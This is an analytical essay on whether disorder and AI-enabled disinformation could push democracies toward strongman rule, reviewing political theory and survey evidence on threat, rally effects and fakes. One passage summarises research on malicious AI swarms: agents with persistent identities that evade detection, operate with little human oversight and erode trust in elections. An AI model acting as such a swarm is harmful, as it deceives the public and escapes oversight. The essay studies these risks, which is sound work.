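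McGuire (2015) states this limitation in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, which extends the earlier model. The king in the model keeps power indefinitely at no cost, and McGuire leaves aside how any group comes to command a government. Another problem, which Thomas Wilke points out in *The Investment Theory of Wars*, is that rulers who profit so much from peaceful production should rarely go to war, but history is full of wars.

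In Olson's bandit model, a ruler can take power without his subjects' consent. Autocrats usually claim that their subjects wanted them to rule, but Olson thought history didn't support the claim. The problem that stops a million people from setting up a government also stops them from overthrowing one, since each rebel bears the full risk and gets a tiny share of the benefit. If Olson is right, a strongman could take over a disorderly country even if its people had become no more willing to trade freedom for safety.

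### Protectors who create the danger

A stationary bandit profits from keeping real order. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) considered rulers who profit from danger. He distinguished a legitimate protector, who sells a shield against a threat he does not control, from a racketeer, who produces both the threat and the shield. He thought many governments operate like racketeers, because they exaggerate or invent threats of war and their own repression and taxes are often the largest threat to their citizens' livelihoods.

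He borrowed the economics from the historian Frederic Lane. If a prince spends 50 million pounds holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line, but collects 75 million in taxes, he gains 25 million in tribute. Lane expected the tribute to depend on who controls the government. Citizens would keep it low, and a self-interested monarch would push it as high as possible. Military officers running the government would also raise its costs by paying themselves well.

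Frightened people will presumably pay more for protection, so a ruler who lives on tribute has a reason to prolong a danger or stage one. This is harder to sustain if people find out that the ruler is behind the danger, or if a rival can protect them for less.

Rule accepted for the sake of order can also improve. European rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars, and when ordinary people resisted vigorously, the rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Resistance achieved more when it had powerful allies, as when much of the English gentry mobilised against Charles I. Rulers also took a long time to gain control of armed force. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began disarming the great lords in the 1620s and soon declared that only the king could use force, but this did not become true for another half-century.

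Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". It shows how protection could become a racket and gives some reason to think European states developed this way, but it cannot establish how often modern governments invent the threats they claim to protect people from.

### Protection companies that merge

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether something like a state could grow out of a market, without a conqueror or a general agreement. People with no state would first form groups to protect one another, then pay companies to protect them. Eventually clients of two different companies would have a dispute, and each company would back its own client.

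He thought this could end in three ways. One company might keep winning until the loser's clients switched to it. Each might win near its own base, so that people moved or switched companies and the two ended up with separate territories. Or they might be evenly matched and agree to accept a common court's rulings to avoid endless fighting. A summary of his theory by Essential Scholars (2023) describes a less dramatic route, in which companies that always agreed would probably merge anyway for efficiency.

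Protection tends towards monopoly because its value, unlike a car's, depends on how strong the protector is compared with its rivals. The second-strongest protector is little use in a dispute with a client of the strongest. Each client who leaves the weaker protector makes it less useful to those who stay.

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, thought competing protection companies could remain separate and settle their disputes by arbitration. In Mises Daily, he also questioned Nozick's assumption that companies would refuse to protect clients who took private revenge, since less restrictive companies might win those clients. The two men disagreed partly about what to call the result, because Nozick accepted that several companies might survive but thought a shared court system would make them very much like one state.

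The owner of a single dominant protection company could become a strongman, whereas several companies under a common court would leave power divided. The same would be true of AI developers if people came to depend on them for protection.

Nozick says a company that openly plundered people would find it harder to keep power than a state does, because many people believe they have a duty to obey the state and pay its taxes. A strongman who wins office legally would start with that advantage.

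### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that people need not choose between disorder and a despotic ruler, according to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*. In their view, a weak state cannot protect people from one another. Communities without a state may still prevent violence, but often through restrictive customs that Acemoglu and Robinson call a "cage of norms". A strong state with a weak society becomes despotic. Liberty exists in the corridor between these dangers, where state and society are both strong and each has to keep growing to match the other.

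*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) presents a formal model of a version of this idea. Elites build state capacity, including the ability to collect taxes, enforce laws and provide services. Everyone else builds the capacity to organise and act together. The two sides compete for power, and the winner sets policy. Once a side's capacity passes a certain threshold, it becomes easier to build more, so early advantages grow.

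Depending on where it starts, a country ends up with a despotic state (as in Prussia), a weak state (Montenegro) or an "inclusive" state (Switzerland), in which the state and society are both strong. The inclusive state eventually becomes the most capable because competition between the state and society keeps both investing, while rulers who already dominate have less reason to.

In this model, the same crisis can make liberty possible in one country and end it in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society has a strength of 6 in two countries, and that liberty requires the state's strength to be within 2 points of society's, a range called the corridor. Attacks lead both governments to add 3 points of strength. A state that began at 2 rises to 5 and enters the corridor, but one that began at 6 rises to 9 and leaves it. A state that began at 2 would also leave the corridor if society's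 strength were only 1. A stronger government after a wave of AI-enabled attacks could therefore be good or bad for liberty, depending largely on how well its citizens can organise against it.

Some reviewers doubt that a country can stay in the corridor. The Cato Institute observes that state power and social power both have to keep growing, and Catalyst's *Book Review* calls the arrangement "inherently unsustainable". In the formal model a balanced country can stay that way indefinitely, but Acemoglu himself calls liberty fragile and thinks that clever constitutional design cannot secure it. He also believes that despotism becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts, which supports the worry about lock-in. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how close a country is to the edge, and it is easy to place a country inside the corridor after learning that it stayed free.

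### Why the ruler should be one person

None of these theories shows that order has to come from a strongman. Hobbes preferred monarchy, but he allowed the sovereign to be "one assembly of men", and his argument from disorder supports an assembly equally well. Nozick thought evenly matched companies would set up a court.

Olson argued that democracy arises from the same self-interest that produces autocrats. If no leader can overpower the others, and their followers live too close together for the country to be divided, the leaders' best option is to share power. His main example is England in 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, and the groups that removed the Stuart king settled on a powerful Parliament, an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights as insurance against one another. Oliver Cromwell had ruled after the civil wars, so the disorder led first to a strongman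 and only decades later to a constitutional settlement.

Wide access to AI could encourage this kind of power-sharing if it stopped any one group from overpowering the rest. But Olson warned that dispersed power can also produce many small autocracies if each leader can hold a separate territory.

Even an autocrat needs help to govern. According to Tilly, every European government before the French Revolution ruled through local magnates. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) also emphasises trust between central officials and local gentry. It describes democracy as extending to all citizens the political privileges that autocrats give to a small class. Whoever restores order has to win the cooperation of many people, and an assembly may be able to do that as well as a monarch can.

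The bandit theory gives one reason to expect a strongman. Someone who stands to collect 25 has a strong motive to raise an army, while each of a million citizens has almost no motive to take risks to defend a constitution. This reasoning is most persuasive where government has collapsed. A democracy suffering frequent attacks still has taxes, police and courts, so nobody has to organise protection from nothing.

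A would-be strongman in such a country has to persuade people that constitutional government cannot recover. In the earlier example, people could accept the ruler and keep 25, or hold out for a restrained government that would leave them about 90, at the risk of continued looting that would leave them 10. Holding out would leave them with more on average if its chance of success is above about 19%. But people who might not survive on 10 could reasonably accept the ruler even if constitutional government would probably recover.

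## How threat changes support for authoritarian government

Researchers have tried to measure how much freedom frightened people will give up by surveying people before and after attacks, or by frightening some of them in experiments. They mostly agree that threat can push opinion towards harsher policies, but disagree about whose opinions it changes. If threat strengthens support for strict rule only among people who already value obedience, it gives a leader who is consolidating power a more committed minority, but if it also wins over people who normally dislike strict rule, it could produce a majority.

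### Two accounts of who changes

An authoritarian predisposition is a fairly stable preference for conformity and obedience over diversity and autonomy. Researchers usually measure it without asking about politics. In Pacific Standard's *Authoritarianism*, the political psychologist Karen Stenner says she asks people which qualities adults should encourage in children. People with a strong predisposition tend to choose obedience and good manners over independence and curiosity. Asking about children avoids the circularity of treating support for harsh policies as evidence of the trait that is supposed to explain that support.

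Stanley Feldman and Stenner (1997), in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism*, proposed that threat activates this predisposition. Stenner later specified that the threat that matters most is normative threat, the perception that shared values are breaking down or that leaders no longer deserve trust. The essay *Authoritarianism in America* quotes her formula from 2005:

intolerance of difference = authoritarian predisposition × normative threat

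Suppose a person's intolerance equals their authoritarian predisposition multiplied by the level of normative threat. If one person has a predisposition of 0.8 and another of 0.2, a threat of 0.1 gives them similar intolerance scores of 0.08 and 0.02. When the threat rises to 0.9, their scores become 0.72 and 0.18. The gap grows from 0.06 to 0.54, though neither person's predisposition has changed. This activation account could explain why intolerance sometimes seems to appear from nowhere. The formula is a simplification, since Stenner found that people with a weak predisposition often become more tolerant under normative threat.

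Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, used two national surveys and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11), Americans with a weak predisposition became more hawkish, moving closer to those with a strong one, whose views did not become more hawkish. On this convergence account, people with a strong predisposition are always on guard, so physical danger changes their views little. If danger moved each of the two people in the example halfway from their starting point to 1, the first would go from 0.8 to 0.9 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6, shrinking the gap between them from 0.6 to 0.3.

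The accounts therefore predict different reactions to the kinds of disorder that AI might cause. In the table, "high scorers" have a strong authoritarian predisposition and "low scorers" a weak one.

| Event | Activation account | Convergence account |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly attack, after which leaders unite | Little change, because authority looks strong | Low scorers move towards high scorers |
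| Deadly attack, after which leaders blame one another | High scorers become more intolerant | Low scorers move towards high scorers |
| Cyberattack that injures nobody | High scorers react if the state looks incompetent or divided | Little change unless people feel physically unsafe |
| Apparent moral breakdown | High scorers become more intolerant, while low scorers stay put or become more tolerant | Little change |

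Neither theory was originally about cyberattacks, so the row on them is an extrapolation. The last row describes a danger that requires no violence. A politician who persuades people that their leaders have betrayed them raises normative threat directly, whether or not AI has made anyone less safe.

### The British election of 2017

The two accounts could both be right if they describe reactions to different threats. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) tested this idea using the 2017 British election campaign. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and on 3 June there was a second deadly attack at London Bridge. The British Election Study was interviewing a different random group of about 1,000 people every day, so the researchers could compare people who answered before the Manchester bombing with people who answered after it. The researchers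 had predisposition scores for 4,136 people, who had answered the questions about children months earlier.

Stevens and Banducci measured physical threat by whether people named terrorism or a related issue as the most important one facing the country. The share who did rose from 12% to 33%. They measured normative threat by how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders on a left-right scale, on the theory that people far from all of them are less likely to trust any government that is likely to form.

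They then compared people who felt little threat with people who felt a lot. The table shows the difference in points on a 100-point scale, where a positive number means a more conservative answer:

| | Low scorers, terrorist threat | High scorers, terrorist threat | Low scorers, normative threat | High scorers, normative threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | +5 | +1 | −11 | +9 |
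| Feeling British more than European | +10 | +1 | −5 | +13 |
| Putting immigration control before access to the European market | +18 | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Keeping nuclear submarines | +9 | −1 | −12 | +5 |

Fear of terrorism brought the groups closer together, as the convergence account predicts, and normative threat drove them apart, as the activation account predicts. The measure of normative threat is open to criticism because people at either political extreme are by definition far from both main parties. High scorers at the extremes may tend to be on the right and low scorers on the left, which would produce part of the pattern without any threat. However, Stevens and Banducci found the same pattern with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy.

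The bombing itself changed opinion much less than these comparisons between people might suggest. Stevens and Banducci estimate that it made low scorers 1.6 percentage points more likely, through both kinds of threat, to prefer the Conservative leader, Theresa May, as prime minister, and high scorers 0.5 points more likely. Low scorers moved 3.7 points towards restricting immigration, and high scorers 5.9 points.

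How leaders respond may determine which kind of threat people feel. After 9/11, Republicans and Democrats sang together on the steps of the Capitol, and trust in government rose. In Britain in 2017, the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, linked the attacks to foreign policy and cuts to police funding, and newspapers attacked him over his past associations. Stevens and Banducci think this difference explains why the British attacks raised normative threat among high scorers and 9/11 did not. They also expect low scorers to return to their old views once the danger passes, whereas a sense that authority has failed may last longer. If so, a consolidator could win broad support just after an attack but would have to rely on a narrower group later.

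### How large the effect is

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022), which combined 1,733 estimates from 326 studies of more than 400,000 people. Godefroidt converted the estimates into correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Exposure to terrorism, or worry or anger about it, had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outsiders, 0.131 with conservative views (a category that includes support for tougher security at the expense of civil liberties), and 0.090 with support for the nation and its leaders.

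A correlation of 0.131 is roughly equivalent to a gap of 0.26 standard deviations between people affected by terrorism and people who are not. When Americans rate the Republican Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the standard deviation is about 27 points, so a gap of that size is about 7 points, such as a rating of 57 instead of a neutral 50. If one affected and one unaffected person were picked at random, the affected person would be the more conservative about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

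Even this modest figure probably overstates the effect of attacks. Nearly half of the studies surveyed people once and compared those who felt more threatened with those who felt less. People who already hold conservative views may worry more about terrorism, which would produce a correlation even if no attack had changed anyone's mind. The correlation with conservative views was 0.178 when researchers measured people's fear or anger. It was 0.072, or about 4 points on the same scale, when they measured exposure to a specific act of violence, for example by comparing interviews from before and after a bombing.

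Most of these studies did not ask about dictatorship. A larger study did ask about authoritarian government, although it too found only correlations. *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research by the psychologist Lucian Conway, who analysed survey answers from 84,677 people in 59 countries. Conway combined more than 20 questions about dangers such as crime, hunger, unemployment, war and voter intimidation into one index of threat, and compared it with support for a strongman, military rule, or decisions by experts without public input. People who felt more threatened were more likely to support such government in every region, whatever their politics. The link was stronger among right-leaning people and in Western countries.

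Conway's results fit the idea that insecurity makes people want a strongman, but they also fit other explanations. Supporters of authoritarian government may be more likely to see danger around them. Some of the threats, such as police intrusion and voter intimidation, were also failures of government. Rigged elections might make people lose faith in democracy without giving them any general wish to obey. Support for rule by experts also does not necessarily mean support for military rule.

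Experiments can test whether threat causes a change in people's preferences, but they often measure something less directly political than support for authoritarian government. In one that Dolan describes, people in 25 countries chose between faces that researchers had altered to look more or less dominant. They were more likely to prefer dominant-looking leaders when they imagined a war. This suggests that threat itself can change what people look for in a leader, but it doesn't show that they want authoritarian government, since elected leaders can look dominant too.

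### Why rally effects are unreliable

Threat might also help a consolidator who is already in office, because it can produce a rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for leaders or institutions after an attack or crisis. With that support, a leader can ask for powers they could not have asked for before. The famous example of a rally effect is George W. Bush, whose approval rose from 51% on 10 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later, according to Nägel, Nivette and Czymara in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*.

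In *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (2024), the same researchers, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara, tested whether this was typical. They looked for every deadly jihadist attack that happened in a country while the European Social Survey was interviewing people there, and found eight usable cases, in France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Russia. For each, they compared how much people interviewed before and after the attack trusted the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians. Including every eligible attack made it less likely that a few striking cases would dominate the results.

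On average, no form of trust changed significantly. Trust in parliament came closest, rising by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily have been chance. But the effects differed widely between attacks. Trust in most institutions rose after the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, while trust in the Russian police and legal system fell after the 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport. The 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market had almost no measurable effect.

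Eight attacks are too few to rule out a small average rally, and the survey was not running during some of Europe's deadliest attacks, including those in Paris in November 2015. But the wider literature also suggests that 9/11 was unusual. In Godefroidt's meta-analysis, the correlation between terrorism and rally effects was 0.224 in studies of 9/11 and 0.061 in the rest. It was close to zero in studies from Israel, which has experienced far more terrorism than most rich democracies.

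A leader therefore cannot count on an attack to bring popularity. Trust in parliament is also unlikely to help a would-be strongman, who may need people to lose that trust. If an attack discredits the government, a challenger who promises to do better may benefit instead.

### How long the effects last

Turkoglu and Chadefaux (2022), in *The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration*, used surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017 to track opinion for up to 30 days after attacks. Terrorists choose their targets, so the places they attack may differ from other places in ways that also affect opinion. The researchers therefore compared successful attacks with failed ones, such as bombs that did not explode, because whether an attack succeeds often depends on luck.

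The day after a successful attack, people's satisfaction with their lives was about 0.25 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, more than half the drop associated with unemployment. The difference was no longer statistically significant after 11 days. Turkoglu and Chadefaux found no effect on satisfaction with the government or attitudes to immigrants. But comparing successful attacks with failed ones may miss some of the effect, because failed attacks frighten people too. After three failed plots to hijack aircraft between 2006 and 2010, monthly British surveys recorded a temporary rise in the perceived risk of terrorism.

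Those surveys also show that fear can last longer after a major attack. People's sense of risk and their anger and anxiety about terrorism stayed high for at least four months after the London bombings of 2005, but mostly faded within about a month after two smaller attacks in 2007 and 2013. Four months is long enough to pass an emergency law or win an election, but people can fear another bombing without wanting different rulers.

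If attacks became common, people might get used to them, and each new attack would change fewer minds. This would weaken the argument that AI-enabled disorder leads to strongmen. *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2026) tested for such desensitization in Western democracies using more than 800 estimates from earlier research. Newer studies found smaller effects, by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, but this trend disappeared after adjusting for the early research's focus on the United States, where effects are larger, and for differences in the attacks and study methods.

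They also compared two attacks at London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, using answers from tens of thousands of visitors to a website that matches voters with parties. Support for tough security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations after the first attack and by 0.12 to 0.13 after the second, a difference too small to show that people had become less responsive. Both effects were still visible on election day, up to two weeks later.

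These results don't necessarily conflict with Turkoglu and Chadefaux's, because the surveys asked about different things. Someone can want the security services to monitor the internet without becoming any happier with the government.

Germann and colleagues suggest that attacks may still be too rare for Western publics to have become desensitized to them. If cyberattacks happened every week, people might come to see them much as they see ordinary crime, or they might conclude that the state had lost control, which would raise normative threat. Research on occasional bombings cannot show which is more likely.

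### Reactions to cyberattacks

Cyberattacks could frighten people less than bombings because they rarely kill anyone, or more because people often don't know who is responsible or how much damage the attackers could do. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the political scientist Ryan Shandler argues that this uncertainty leads people to imagine the worst, and that even a minor attack can make them sacrifice civil liberties for security. He gives the example of a supposed major cyberattack on a Florida water plant, which turned out to be an employee's mistake.

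*The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022) lists three effects: less trust in government, demands for military action and support for the loss of civil liberties. The loss of trust is close to the opposite of a rally. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, as many as 83% of residents surveyed after one incident reported less trust in the government and security agencies, and 32% reported a near-total loss of confidence. The most common emotion was dread. People asked about trust straight after an incident may exaggerate how much their views have changed.

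If cyberattacks mainly make the state look incompetent, they resemble normative threat more than physical danger. Under the activation account, they would then strengthen the authoritarian views of people who score high on authoritarianism, and either leave low scorers' views unchanged or make them more liberal. An attack that shut down hospitals and killed people could affect both groups.

The reaction may also be weaker when the attackers are anonymous. In Godefroidt's meta-analysis, terrorism increased hostility most towards groups that people associated with the perpetrators. If nobody knows who broke into a bank, people have no obvious group to blame unless a politician names one.

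There is much less evidence on cyberattacks than on terrorism. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues point out in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (2024) that scholars had not established whether the type and outcome of an attack affect support for surveillance, and that most studies covered a single country. Both gaps matter because AI could cause harms ranging from stolen passwords to a pandemic, in countries with very different governments.

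### From survey answers to dictatorship

Most of this research concerns Islamist terrorism in rich countries. Islamist attacks account for 61% of the estimates in Godefroidt's meta-analysis, and far-right attacks for only 2%. Terrorism by non-Islamist groups had a weaker link with conservative views and no significant link with hostility to outsiders, so people may be reacting partly to who the attackers are. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside Western countries and Israel, and none in Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. The evidence is therefore weakest for the countries with the most fragile institutions, where prolonged disorder might do the most political damage.

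The surveys also measure only small steps towards authoritarianism. In Britain in 2017, the "conservative shift" included views on public housing and the environment, and many people who want less public housing or environmental protection would still strongly defend elections. Support for coercive policies also depends on the target. In survey experiments published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Americans' support for such policies tended to fall significantly when they were prompted to think of the targets as US citizens, and to rise when the targets were foreigners. Foreigners have reason to worry about this, but it suggests that a ruler would lose support by using the same powers against the majority.

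Small shifts in attitude can still matter in countries where support for authoritarian measures is already close to a threshold, such as a majority. Suppose that 20% of people would accept the suspension of parliament, and that an attack moves everyone towards accepting it by 0.16 standard deviations. That is the average effect of an Islamist attack that Germann and colleagues found across a range of political attitudes. The share would rise to about 25%. If it had started at 45%, it would rise to about 51%, a majority. The starting figures are invented, and nobody has shown that attacks move this particular attitude by as much as the average.

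Politicians may also act on what they think frightened voters want, which Godefroidt notes could turn a small or brief change in opinion into lasting policy. Yet several democracies kept their courts and elections through decades of terrorism, whereas voters in El Salvador approved of emergency rule after years of gang violence far deadlier than anything in these European studies. Both outcomes followed years of violence, so surveys taken within a month of a single bombing are a poor guide to them.

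## Mass falsehood and the demand for an official judge of truth

The spread of AI could also leave people unsure which attacks, scandals and election results are real. In one version of the argument about strongmen, fabrications become easy to make but checking claims remains hard, so people lose confidence that they can tell true from false and eventually let an authority decide for them. Whoever controls that authority could then declare criticism false and punish it.

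The last step is the most doubtful. People who no longer trust their own judgement might stop following the news, or rely only on sources that share their politics, rather than demand an official judge of truth. Both reactions harm democracy, and a passive or divided public may find it harder to resist a consolidator. But neither gives anyone new powers, as a public demand for an official judge could.

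### Cheap fabrication and costly checking

Readers already find falsehoods written by AI about as believable as those written by people. In an experiment reported in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants rated their trust in fake news articles about climate change, gender and vaccines. They trusted the AI-written articles as much as the human-written ones, and trusted AI's anti-vaccine articles more. AI mainly changes the cost, since it can write thousands of such articles for very little money.

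Checking a claim still takes time, because somebody has to find out where a photograph came from or telephone a witness. If fact-checkers can examine 20 claims a day, and the number of false claims rises from 40 to 4,000, the share they can check falls from half to 0.5%. But most false claims reach almost nobody, and checkers can start with the ones that spread, so a propagandist has to get people to notice false claims as well as produce many of them.

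AI "swarms" could help propagandists make a falsehood seem widely believed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people react, and need little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same messages, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved alike. A swarm's members could differ in slang, opinions and posting times, and spend months in a community before pushing a story. People judge partly by what their peers seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could be more persuasive than any single fake account.

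Schroeder and colleagues also connect swarms to authoritarian rule. They describe an extreme possibility in which agents spread doubts about courts, electoral commissions and official statistics until postponing an election or rejecting its result seems acceptable. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, describes the full capabilities as still emerging. It compares Mali with Ethiopia, where the state itself organises online propaganda. A government like Ethiopia's could use swarms to defend its own power, so the danger is not limited to countries with weak states.

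### Flooding as a tool of rule

Information flooding means publishing so much false, distracting or low-quality material that reliable information becomes hard to find or trust. Governments did this long before AI could write. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes flooding from two other kinds of censorship. "Fear" means punishing people for speaking, and "friction" means making information inconvenient to reach, for example by slowing a website or rearranging search results.

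Open censorship can backfire by drawing attention to whatever the government wants to hide. When China blocked Instagram, many people who had never evaded the national firewall began to do so. Flooding people with distractions is harder to notice, and it works because most people are too impatient to search through them. Roberts thinks flooding is the most likely method in democracies, where laws protecting free speech limit the use of fear and friction.

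*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzes leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district. The emails contained 43,757 posts that the office's commentators had written while posing as ordinary citizens. Extrapolating from these, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. Most of the posts cheered for China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. Almost none argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had assumed that such posts did. The timing of the posts was closely coordinated, apparently to distract people from events that might lead to protests.

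Russian propaganda relies more on contradiction. In RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), the social scientist Christopher Paul describes a "firehose of falsehood" that is massive, fast and continuous, with no commitment to truth or even consistency. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. International investigators traced the missile to a Russian army brigade, but by then Russian officials and media had put out a long list of grievances, questions and competing explanations. CREST's *Russia and Disinformation* argues that such campaigns aim to undermine the idea that a true version of events exists. They also make more work for fact-checkers, who must debunk each version separately.

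In both countries, an established government did the flooding. The cases therefore show how a ruler can keep power, which is the last step in the argument, but not how disorder brings a strongman to power. Neither government needed its people to ask for a judge of truth, because distraction and doubt were enough. People long suspected China of hiring as many as two million writers, more than any opposition party or private company could afford. AI could make the method available to others by doing much of that work.

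### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people who never make one. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, pointed out that once the public knows AI can fabricate convincing video, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit they called the "liar's dividend". It grows as people learn more about the danger of fakes, including through public education. They feared that if truth came to seem a matter of opinion, power would go to those whose opinions were most prominent, which would favour authoritarian leaders.

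In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether calling a real scandal fake works for politicians. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

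Among people who read about the scandal, the first statement raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with saying nothing, and the second raised it by 0.21. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44% of people who saw no denial thought the politician had made the offensive remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read the two statements. When people saw the scandal on video instead, the tactic failed in three of four tests.

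Calling a story fake was more effective than apologising, but not significantly more effective than a plain denial. So awareness of fakes may add little to the advantage liars have always had, although it may also have made plain denials more believable. The statements did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence, and in a further experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. The weak results against video are less reassuring now, because the last of the five experiments took place in November 2022 and convincing AI video has since become much easier to make.

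A false accusation of fakery can threaten a government as well as save a career. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. The allegation that it was a deepfake, a realistic AI fabrication, helped to provoke a failed military coup.

### What constant lying does to judgement

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought mass lying did the most harm to people's ability to judge. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), she argued that people who hear lies in place of facts for long enough become cynical and refuse to believe anything, whether it is a lie or a well-established fact. In an interview with the French writer Roger Errera in the 1970s, she said that when everyone always lies to the public, "nobody believes anything any longer". Such people, she said, cannot make up their minds or act, and a ruler can do what he pleases with them.

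Berkowitz (2024), in *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations*, traces a popular misquotation of this passage that describes constant lying as "aimed at" destroying belief. Arendt actually described the loss of belief as a consequence of lying, whatever the liar intended. The difference matters for AI because thousands of fraudsters, advertisers and campaigners might produce the same cynicism without anyone planning it.

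But Arendt was describing people without a free press, under a government that keeps rewriting its own history. When lies come from many sides and reporters can contradict them, people have more information for judging what is true. She also thought that facts are stubborn, and that courts and universities can preserve them if governments leave those institutions out of the struggle for power.

Arendt's cynics do not look for an honest authority either. In a passage from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that Berkowitz quotes, followers who see proof that their leaders lied claim to have known all along, and admire the leaders' cleverness. Such loyalty would help someone consolidating power who already has a movement, but it does not involve wanting anyone to rule on what is true.

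### The limits of detectors

A reliable detector of fakes would remove much of the problem. Consider one that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. How far people should trust its warnings depends on how common fakes are. For every 10,000 items, it would give these results:

| Share of items that are fake | Fakes it flags | Real items it flags | Chance that a flagged item is fake |
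|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | about 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | about 16% |

In the last row, most warnings are wrong because there are 99 real items for every fake. A government that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about five genuine items for each fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording could also try several detectors until one called it fake. If ten detectors each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

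Checking the flagged items again helps a lot, as long as the second check makes different mistakes. In the last row, a second detector of the same quality would flag about 90 of the 95 fakes but only 25 of the 495 real items, so an item that failed both checks would be fake about 78% of the time. If both detectors were trained on the same examples, they might make the same mistakes, and the second would add little. This is a practical reason to have several independent judges of truth. A reporter who phones witnesses is especially useful because a reporter's errors have little to do with a detector's.

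### An experiment with newspaper readers

Paul expected flooding to damage reliable sources too, because people who learn to distrust most of what they read will also discount the few sources that deserve trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested a similar idea with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got only 28% of its answers right. The other answered questions about where news pictures had been taken and got 88% right. Most people in the first group therefore learned that they could not spot fakes.

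Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, and their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.05. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell by about 0.02 points on a scale that went up to 3. Yet over the next three days they visited its website 2.5% more often than the other group. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions, a difference of 1.1 percentage points.

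The researchers explain this with a model in which people value a source for being more accurate than the alternatives. Suppose readers expect 5% of the newspaper's stories and 20% of stories elsewhere to mislead them. If AI raises those figures to 10% and 40%, readers trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage grows from 15 to 30 percentage points. Paul was right that trust in good sources would fall, but people may use them more anyway.

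The effects were small, and the increase in visits was no longer statistically clear after the first five days. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. About 94% of the participants were already subscribers, and the quiz did not change how often light readers visited. The experiment is good evidence that worried people turn to sources they already rely on, but those sources may not be accurate. People who trust a partisan channel might respond to the same quiz by watching more of it. The quiz also lowered trust in Germany's public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, so the experiment provides no evidence that doubt pushes people towards more official sources. It did not measure whether participants wanted the state to control what others could publish.

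### Small effects on belief

Many researchers doubt that disinformation changes much. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the best-known case, the Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 American election. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. According to the University of Bamberg's *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation*, current evidence largely suggests that disinformation has limited reach and effects. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed, although they worry about it a lot.

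Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign depended on human workers, who were slow and expensive, and that it also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout would miss. AI removes the reliance on human workers. That makes a larger effect possible but doesn't show that one has occurred, and readers still have limited time to read the additional articles.

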